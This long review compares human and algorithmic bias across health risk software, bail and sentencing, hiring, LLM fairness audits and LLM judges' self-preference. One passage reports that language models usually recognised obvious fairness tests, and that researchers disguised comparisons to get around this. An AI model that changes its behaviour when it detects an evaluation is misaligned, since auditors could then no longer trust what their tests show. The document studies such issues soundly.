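- **Equal selection rates:** Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients whom the software selected automatically, so it appeared to favour them.
- **Equal treatment of identical cases:** The software did not use race, so changing a patient's race would have left the score the same.
- **Calibration for cost:** The software passed, because equal scores meant roughly equal costs.

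The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically if equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection. That figure measures the gap and does not predict what better software would achieve. The researchers also trained two models and compared the patients each ranked as highest-risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group, so it was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

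The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then used the same data and method to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment, and at the time of publication they still hoped to include such changes in a later version of the product.

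Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

Stinson lists choosing the problem as the first of several stages at which bias can enter a system, before anyone collects data. The health software would still be biased even if its spending records were perfectly accurate.

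### Audits of language models

A large language model may have no documented target and no fixed cutoff, so auditors often test it by changing one fact in a case. Name-swap tests of hiring use this method, including the audit of 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, shows how much preparation a fair comparison takes. It changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the symptoms, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. It excluded conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where sex matters medically. As a control, it also replaced one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If a model changes its answer as often after that swap as after a change of gender, it is probably reacting to small differences in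 wording rather than to gender.

This control is important because an answer can change without bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites triage audits in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be noise, which favours neither sex. The review also describes an audit that compared models' decisions with patients' later outcomes. Homelessness, age and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

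In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) separated noise from bias in 16 models that sentenced defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of facts. They excluded some types of crime where the changed fact could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

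The researchers measured how often a change altered a model's sentence, which they called inconsistency, and whether it moved sentences in a consistent direction, which they called bias. They also checked whether the model's sentences were further from the real ones for some groups than for others. This third measure can miss bias. If the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is biased against women but is off by 50 months for both groups.

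Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the 16 models. Larger and newer models were no fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of human judges showed more bias, possibly because the judges' sentences were biased in the same way. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not have the judges decide the same cases again with one fact changed.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) got a more reassuring result from newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used names to signal race and gender, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

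The two audits do not directly contradict each other, because a name is a weaker signal than a plain statement of someone's sex or ethnicity, and the newer study used only 12 basic profiles in each field. For hiring, it ruled out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier research, but it did not do so for lending or emergency care. The person listed first gained 0.11 of a place in the rankings on average, about as large an effect as any demographic difference.

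Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious test. The models ranked four applications as equal every time when they differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then hid the comparison by giving the four applicants different qualifications, which they balanced across groups over many rankings. Only 2% of the models' answers then mentioned a fairness test.

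Identical applications should be ranked equally, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties show little about how the models rank applicants who differ in many ways, as real applicants do. Psychologists face a similar problem when judges may have guessed the purpose of an experiment.

### AI judges and their own answers

AI developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, then use the grades to rank products and train new ones. These AI judges can react to irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 such biases and found that most judges were highly susceptible, although some of the models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

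A model may also favour its own answers, much as a skating judge favours compatriots. Researchers used to measure this self-preference by comparing the scores a model gave its own answers with those it gave others' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues object in *Beyond the Surface* that this confuses bias with quality, because a model that writes better answers should give them higher scores.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to solve this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the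 second time. The researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times.

They subtracted a baseline from that figure. The baseline was how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, so it was biased against itself by 23 points.

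Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. On a simple check, seven of the twenty picked the clearly better of two answers less than 80% of the time. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four favoured other models' answers by more than eight points, and three fell in between.

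The baseline removes less of a judge's general preference for a certain length or style than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is roughly half the rate at which the judge makes a firm choice. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still seem to favour itself. "Equal quality" also depends on the preferences of the two models that did the scoring.

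The same difficulty arises with sports judges, who may favour their compatriots or simply share their idea of good style. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the two by disguising who wrote each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, which suggests that models partly respond to familiar wording. But when the researchers removed more of the stylistic differences, self-preference returned. They suggest that models can also recognise their own answers by meaning. A model might also prefer an answer because it makes the same points the model would, without recognising the answer as its own.

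The comparison with sport is only partial. Sports judges usually favour their compatriots, but about as many models were biased against their own answers as in favour of them. Skating judges also know which country each skater represents, while nobody told the models who had written the answers. Favouring other models from the same company would be more like favouring compatriots, but Yang and colleagues did not separate that from self-preference.

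Models' self-preference also depends on how they are told to judge. The researchers asked four models with high self-preference to make separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

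### Which tests would work on a human judge

Researchers can compare selection rates for both people and machines if the cases are comparable. They can also estimate error rates for both, although selective labels make this difficult in bail cases, where researchers can observe whether defendants reoffend or miss court only if they are released.

Calibration is harder to test in a human judge, because a bail judge normally announces a decision rather than a probability. A court could ask judges to write down their estimate of each defendant's chance of missing court before they rule. If the judges cooperated, researchers could check after several hundred cases whether Black and white defendants given a 30% chance by the same judge missed court at the same rate.

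An auditor can test a program for bias by rerunning a defendant's case with only the sex changed and checking whether the score changes. If the program gives varying scores for the same input, the auditor can repeat the test hundreds of times. This test does not work properly on a judge, because a judge who has just sentenced a man cannot forget the case and sentence a woman for the same crime. Experiments with invented cases can reveal an average bias across a group of judges, but rarely the bias of one judge.

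An auditor with enough access can also change a program's target and train it again. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the choice of target because they had the software's inputs, predictions and the goal its designers had set. They note that outside researchers usually lack this access and can document a disparity without learning its cause. Researchers cannot run the same retraining test on a judge, because they cannot change one part of the judge's education, repeat it and compare the results.

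These advantages depend on what the owner of a program allows. ProPublica had thousands of COMPAS scores but not the formula, so its reporters could not enter a defendant's record again with one answer changed. They had to compare different people, as researchers do with judges. Anyone can send altered cases to a publicly available language model, but the company may replace the model at any time, and auditors then have to test the new one.

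## Direct comparisons of human and machine decisions on the same cases

Researchers have compared people and machines on the same decisions using bail records, invented cases, job applications and a randomised trial in a working court. Some found that the machine did better, and others found that the people did. The results differed partly because the machines ranged from a nine-factor checklist to a large language model.

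### What bail records leave out

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe what the 20 jailed defendants would have done. If all 100 had been released, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if all 20 had appeared, to 32%, if none had. This missing information, known as the selective labels problem, complicates even a simple comparison between the judge and a program.

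Suppose a program also releases 80 people, but not all the same ones. It jails ten people the judge released, five of whom missed court, and releases ten people the judge jailed. Jailing the first ten prevents five failures to appear, while releasing the other ten adds between zero and ten. The program's total would therefore be between 7 and 17, compared with the judge's 12, so it is impossible to tell from the records which did better.

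Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with similar charges and criminal records. But the judge may have jailed someone because of something the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case the jailed defendants are riskier than the released defendants they are matched with, and the assumption makes the program look better than it is.

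Judges have the same gap in their knowledge. When a released defendant disappears, the mistake is visible, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* notes that this imbalance may make decision-makers too harsh.

Judges may also have aims other than prediction, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge might jail someone without dependants who has a 25% chance of missing court, but release a single parent with a 30% chance because jail would leave the children without a carer. A program that considered only risk would do the reverse, and fewer people would miss court, but this would not show that the judge had predicted badly. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law gives judges a narrower task in bail decisions.

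### Learning from lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used bail records from New York City to try to overcome both obstacles. They trained a program on what defendants did after release. The program builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and combines them to estimate risk.

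Like the study of race and bail in New York, this study relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. A lenient judge's records show what happened to many people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The invented figures below show how this helps.

| | Released out of 100 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's 90, minus the ten whom the program rates riskiest | 80 | 12 |

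Six of the ten people whom the program would jail missed court. The researchers know this because the lenient judge released all ten. The program would release 80 people, the same number as the stricter judge, but 12 of them would miss court instead of 15. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

The method can only add detentions to those the lenient judge ordered, so it cannot show what would happen if the program released some of the ten people whom even that judge jailed. To simulate replacing the judges completely, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those outcomes, and they tried different assumptions about how much riskier such defendants were than their records suggested.

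In these simulations, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, rather than offences such as robbery. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges were deliberately lenient towards defendants with jobs or families.

The program could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention, but this does not show whether it would meet the other fairness standards raised in the COMPAS dispute.

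Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' errors. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

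A program trained to copy the judges' decisions, rather than to predict defendants' behaviour, also did better than the judges. This makes sense if the judges' rules are reasonable on average but the judges apply them unevenly, because the copy keeps the general rule and drops much of the variation from case to case. Texas magistrates, who often disagreed about similar cases, may also apply their rules unevenly.

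### Which decisions count as mistakes

A judge who releases riskier people than the program would may have different priorities. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same New York records but assumed much less about what the judges wanted. The basic idea is that a judge who predicts well and applies one standard to everyone should not release people riskier than those the judge jails.

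In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants over 40, releases 80 and jails 20. Six of the 80 miss court. Lenient colleagues release 95 of every 100 similar defendants, and ten of the 95 miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court, the total would be only 15 in 100. So at most nine of the 20 defendants this judge jailed, or 45%, would have missed court, while 55% of the defendants under 25 whom the judge releases do miss court.

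The judge is therefore jailing some older defendants who are less risky than some of the younger defendants being released. Unless the judge wants to be easier on the young, this is a mistake in prediction. The calculation doesn't require knowing exactly what the jailed defendants would have done, only the worst they could have done.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reported. The true share may be higher, because an unusual preference could also explain some judges' bad predictions.

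According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that a program improved on the judges if it replaced only the decisions in which they made systematic mistakes. Whether it improved on them when it replaced every decision depended on how one weighs jailing people against having them miss court. This weakens the case for automating all bail decisions, but it supports the view that some judges need help with some of them.

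### A score that was harsher than the judges

Unlike the program in the New York simulations, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used in real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it compared less well with judges than the New York program had.

At a first hearing there, a court official decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must pay cash bail. The PSA gives separate scores for the risk of missing court, of a new arrest and of a new arrest for a violent crime, and a fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In a randomised trial, the official received the scores and recommendation in about half the cases. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, these officials, whom the researchers call judges, are court commissioners and are free to ignore the recommendation.

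The table uses counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the judge did not see it.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both for a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge for a signature bond, PSA for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
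| Judge for cash bail, PSA for a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and PSA both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. The judges required it in about 25%, whether or not they had seen the recommendation.

To compare the PSA with the unaided judges, the researchers needed only the cases where the two disagreed. In the 20.7% of cases where only the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show whether the person was arrested again. Selective labels were a problem only in the 9.4% of cases where only the judge chose cash bail.

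This is enough to show that the PSA was harsher than the judges on people who would have avoided a new arrest. Even if all of the 9.4% would have avoided one, the assumption most favourable to the PSA, it would have produced more false positives than the judges as long as at least half of the 20.7% would have too. About three-quarters of people in the whole trial avoided a new arrest.

It is less clear whether the PSA was less accurate overall. The number of people it would have wrongly released did not differ significantly from the judges' number. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues could say with confidence that the judges did better only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. If the two errors count equally, the overall result is ambiguous, although the PSA made significantly more errors for non-white defendants.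 The PSA did not clearly do better than the judges at any weighting they tried.

For violent crime, the 2024 version of the study found that the judges did better even if an unnecessary demand for bail is treated as only 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. But only about 5% of people in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime, so this measure counts almost any demand for bail as an error, even though some may have been sensible precautions against a missed court date.

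### How the choice of tool affects the result

The New York and Wisconsin findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues built a new program from the city's data and, in their main comparison, had it release as many people as the judges did, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA, a simple points score, together with the formula that sets how much risk calls for cash bail.

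A tool can therefore rank people well and still be too harsh if its designers set the threshold too low. The published comparison doesn't show whether the PSA would do better or worse than the judges if its threshold were raised so that it recommended cash bail in only 25% of cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It produced more false positives than the judges and more errors overall. They had told it to require bail if the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold, so it had to choose its own. The result shows that this model with these instructions was a poor substitute for the judges, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026 or about a model trained on the county's own cases.

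### Predicting reoffending from the same facts

Experiments can avoid selective labels by using past defendants whose later behaviour is known. Participants only have to predict that behaviour, so other aims should not affect their answers.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared human predictions with those of COMPAS in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The majority prediction of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

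The participants' error rates also differed by race. Although the descriptions did not mention race, they wrongly predicted, by majority, a new arrest for 37% of Black defendants who were not arrested again and 27% of white ones. The figures for COMPAS were 40% and 25%. The participants, who had no legal training, thus produced a gap similar to the one that made COMPAS notorious. This is consistent with what different rearrest rates in the two groups would produce, and it suggests that hiding race from a human judge would not equalise error rates.

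Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. This weakens the case for COMPAS as much as the comparison with people does, because it means a complicated commercial product was little more accurate than a formula based on two facts in the court file.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people in three other datasets, and also when both received more information about each defendant. These findings weaken the conclusion many readers drew from the original experiment, that amateurs predict as well as machines.

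Feedback made a particularly large difference. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues gave no feedback, the gap between people and algorithms was much wider. Immediate feedback can help people quickly learn how common reoffending is and adjust. A bail judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did and never learns what a jailed one would have done, so the version without feedback is closer to a real court.

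The experiments also gave participants a short list of relevant facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that real judges receive police reports, victims' statements and other material of uneven value. Experiments that leave out this extra material can't show whether it makes judges' predictions better or worse.

### A language model and federal judges decide an appeal

Much of a judge's work involves applying the law rather than predicting behaviour. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. In the invented case, an international court had convicted a man of war crimes. Across versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the precedent either supported the conviction or counted against it.

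Precedent is legally relevant to such an appeal, while the defendant's likeability is not. Yet the federal judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant and showed little sign of following the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

If the purpose of the appeal is to apply the law, the judges were biased towards a sympathetic defendant, and GPT-4o was less biased. Posner and Saran do not conclude that it would make a better judge. They call it a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules whether or not the result seems just, and many lawyers think a good judge sometimes needs to consider that as well.

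The evidence about the judges is also thin. Each of the 31 decided the appeal once, so the groups were small and a few different votes would have changed the result. The researchers could run GPT-4o many times, which makes its behaviour in this case much more certain but doesn't show how it would behave in other cases. Spamann and Klöhn had also published their experiment years earlier, so the model's training data may have included a description of it.

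*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by Posner and Saran, tested newer models using another experiment, in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Some versions of the case used a firm rule, and others used a flexible standard under which the judge weighs several connections to each state. Departing from the firm rule is hard to defend, but a judge who disagreed with the researchers under the flexible standard was not necessarily wrong. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore better evidence of strict, consistent application of the law than of good judgment.

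### The same résumé under different names

Hiring is one of the few areas where researchers can run nearly the same test on people and machines. They send both similar applications under names that suggest different races or sexes.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) reports the largest such test of US employers. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names, and the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for those with distinctively Black names. Men and women received about the same number of replies on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

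A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant ignored by one of these companies may therefore still get fair treatment elsewhere. That would be less likely if many employers used the same biased program.

Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on five language models in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and experience. They gave women higher scores than similar men and Black men lower scores than similar white men. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change an applicant's chances by roughly one to three percentage points.

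That is close to the 2.1 points in the test of employers, but the two figures measure different things. Kline and his co-authors counted calls and emails from employers about real vacancies, while the figure for the models depends on a hiring threshold that the researchers chose. The employers' replies may also not have been purely human decisions, since large companies often use software to sort applications before a recruiter reads them.

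The models were about as biased against Black men as the employers were. But the models also favoured women over men, while the employers had no average preference between the two.

The five language models in this test are now old. The 2026 audits by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Ul Haq and colleagues covered newer models, with mixed results. No equally large test of employers has used the same applications as these audits, so there is no current direct comparison between employers and language models.

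### Judges who have a score in front of them

Courts normally use risk scores to advise judges, and the Wisconsin trial was mainly meant to test whether that advice improves decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the data, describes the trial as the first randomised test of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal cases. Earlier experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines.

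Randomisation gives researchers a way around selective labels. Chance decided when the judge saw the PSA, so the two sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. In an invented example, each set has 100 people, and the judge releases 57 harmless people without the PSA and 60 with it. The second set must then contain three fewer harmless people who had to pay bail:

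change in false positives = harmless people released without the PSA − harmless people released with it

Here the difference in false positives between the two sets is 57 − 60 = −3, although the researchers still don't know how many there were in either set. They can count false negatives directly, because those are people whom the judge released and the police later arrested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors when the judge saw the PSA. This was also true for men and women and for white and non-white defendants separately.

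One reason is that the judges changed few decisions. Seeing the PSA raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the share of recommendations that judges followed, but judges agreed at about that rate without seeing the PSA.

So even if every additional agreement had corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by less than six points. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. But the standard error of the change in total errors is about 3.5 points, by a rough calculation from the trial's counts that doesn't adjust for differences between cases. The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed an improvement of four or five points, which would matter to a court that hears thousands of cases.

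The analysis also used interim data, from around 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers looked for types of case in which showing judges the PSA would help and found only a small group, where the risk scores were fairly high and the PSA also flagged a risk of violence. Showing judges the PSA only in those cases would reduce the overall error rate by about one percentage point.

Studies of other courts and tools also suggest modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias in their methods. Most were not randomised, and courts often adopt a score at the same time as other reforms.

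### When advice affects some defendants differently

A risk score can change which defendants go to jail even if it leaves the average decision unchanged. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave judges hypothetical cases in which the defendant was either affluent or relatively poor, and gave some of the judges a risk estimate as well. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports the results.

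| | Chance of jail without a risk estimate | Chance of jail with one |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Averaging the two rows gives about 53% with or without the estimate, so the overall jail rate alone would have shown no effect. Without the estimate, judges were easier on the poorer defendant, perhaps because they saw hardship as a partial excuse. The estimate may have led them to see poverty as a sign of future crime instead. An audit of the score could not detect this change, because it came from how judges used the score.

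*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2024) examines real sentencing decisions in Virginia, which had introduced a risk score to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison or jail. Judges often departed from the score's recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, employment, marital status and race all helped predict when they did.

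Judges often treated young defendants more leniently than their risk scores implied. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their scores, but many judges also consider them less blameworthy. A score that predicts only reoffending cannot account for blameworthiness, so at least some of this leniency reflects the judges' other aims rather than mistakes.

Racial differences in sentencing are harder to explain in that way. When judges departed from the recommendations, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. This may reflect racial bias in how judges used their freedom to override the score. But judges also know facts about a case that researchers do not, and if some of those facts correlate with race, they could explain part of the gap.

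Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been locked up, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score. The increase in reoffending could therefore be larger if judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did. In practice, the score's influence on judges declined over time, which suggests that judges were not coming to rely on it blindly.

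### The judges who beat the algorithm

Overriding a score is useful only if the judge knows something the score misses. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail cases randomly assigned to judges.

Researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 140 of the 800 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have done so, the judge's overrides made the predictions worse. This comparison does not penalise a judge for overriding the algorithm simply to release more people, because the algorithm has to release the same number.

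In the working paper, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Judges can therefore have valuable information and still, on average, make a good tool's predictions worse.

To find out what the better judges were doing, the economists collected details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having one did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups considered facts beyond the score, but the better judges seem to have chosen more informative ones.

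The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group was very small, and some of its members may have done well partly by luck. A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the score would first need enough of each judge's past cases to separate skill from luck. It could instead add the more informative facts to the score, so that defendants would benefit from them whichever judge was on duty.

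## Experiments on how people react to biased humans and biased machines

People can react differently to a hiring manager and a hiring program that mark down women by the same amount. Psychologists measure this difference with vignettes, which were also used in the experiments on sitting judges, and change only whether a person or a program made the biased decision.

In most of these experiments, people reacted more strongly to a person who discriminated than to a machine that did the same, but in one careful experiment on loans, they rated the machine's decisions as less fair than a person's.

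### A specialist or an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies, most of them about an invented company called AeonTech. An outside audit finds that AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers, although many apply. In the first stage of hiring, every application gets one to five stars, and only the best-rated ones reach a committee. Some participants read that a human resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars, while others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

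In Study 2, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at these "discriminatory actions" on a scale from 0 to 100. Outrage averaged 73.4 toward the specialist and 61.1 toward the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 times the typical spread of individual answers, a measure psychologists call d and use to compare experiments with different scales. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who read about the specialist would be more outraged about 62% of the time.

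| Study and participants | What they rated | Human | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, 770 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 73.4 | 61.1 | 0.42 |
| Study 5, 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.60 | 6.16 | 0.34 |
| Study 6, US and Canada | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.28 |
| Study 3, 458 Americans | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 60.2 | 64.5 | Not significant |
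| Study 8, 225 men, US and Canada | The company's legal liability (0–100) | 66.6 | 49.1 | 0.61 |

Bigman and colleagues first recruited 240 people for Study 2. The gap in outrage was not significant (p = 0.098), so they publicly registered a plan to enlarge the sample and then raised the total to about 800. Testing the data twice makes a false positive more likely. This can hardly explain the final result in Study 2, which was far beyond the usual threshold for significance. It is more of a concern in Study 6, where the researchers also added participants after a non-significant result and the final p-value was 0.006. They report that both results remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

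The best estimate of the gap in outrage among the general public probably comes from a replication with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. It found a d of 0.26, which means that if one person who read about a human and one who read about an algorithm were picked at random, the first would be more outraged about 57% of the time. Men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a human, discriminated against women. The difference was smaller among women and only borderline significant (p = 0.052). Smaller replications found gaps for age discrimination (d = 0.34) and race discrimination (d = 0.39 and 0.80).

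People still felt considerable outrage at the algorithm, averaging 61 out of 100, and the Norwegian technology workers scored its discrimination above 6 out of 7. The researchers found no significant difference between the human and the algorithm in how strongly those workers wanted the company to apologise or get rid of the culprit.

### Perceived prejudice

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's because they see less prejudice behind it. In Study 2, participants also rated whether the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and did not want to hire them. Perceived prejudice averaged 74.7 for the specialist and 59.4 for the algorithm, a gap of 15.3 points. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with 0.85 points more outrage. Multiplying 15.3 by 0.85 gives 13 points,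 slightly more than the full 12.3-point gap in outrage.

The numbers fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the same people rated their outrage and the culprit's prejudice within minutes of each other. Someone who is already furious may call the culprit sexist out of anger. A better test is to change how prejudiced the algorithm seems and see whether outrage changes too.

Study 6 varied the description of the firm that wrote the program. When the firm was hostile to women, outrage at the algorithm averaged 5.83 out of 7, about the same as for the human specialist. When women ran the firm and it paid both sexes equally, outrage averaged 4.96. But the researchers acknowledge that participants may have been annoyed at the firm for underpaying women and carried that annoyance over to its software.

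Study 7 avoided this problem by leaving the programmers out. Some participants read that the algorithm was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes, while others read that it was a tool for computing. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8. Based on the study's own figures, outrage should also have risen by about nine points, but it stayed about the same (52.1 and 51.8). Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike machine also invites trust and forgiveness, which cancelled the effect. That is possible, but they had predicted a rise and did not measure either.

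Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, found that people had less desire to punish algorithms than humans. The difference was only marginally significant in the first experiment (d = 0.27) and larger in the second (d = 0.38). Xu and colleagues attributed it to free will rather than prejudice. In one experiment, the desire to punish averaged 4.98 for a human, 4.56 for an algorithm with free will and 3.94 for an algorithm without it. In another, making the algorithm more humanlike raised the desire to punish it from 4.43 to 4.97, still below the 5.52 for a human.

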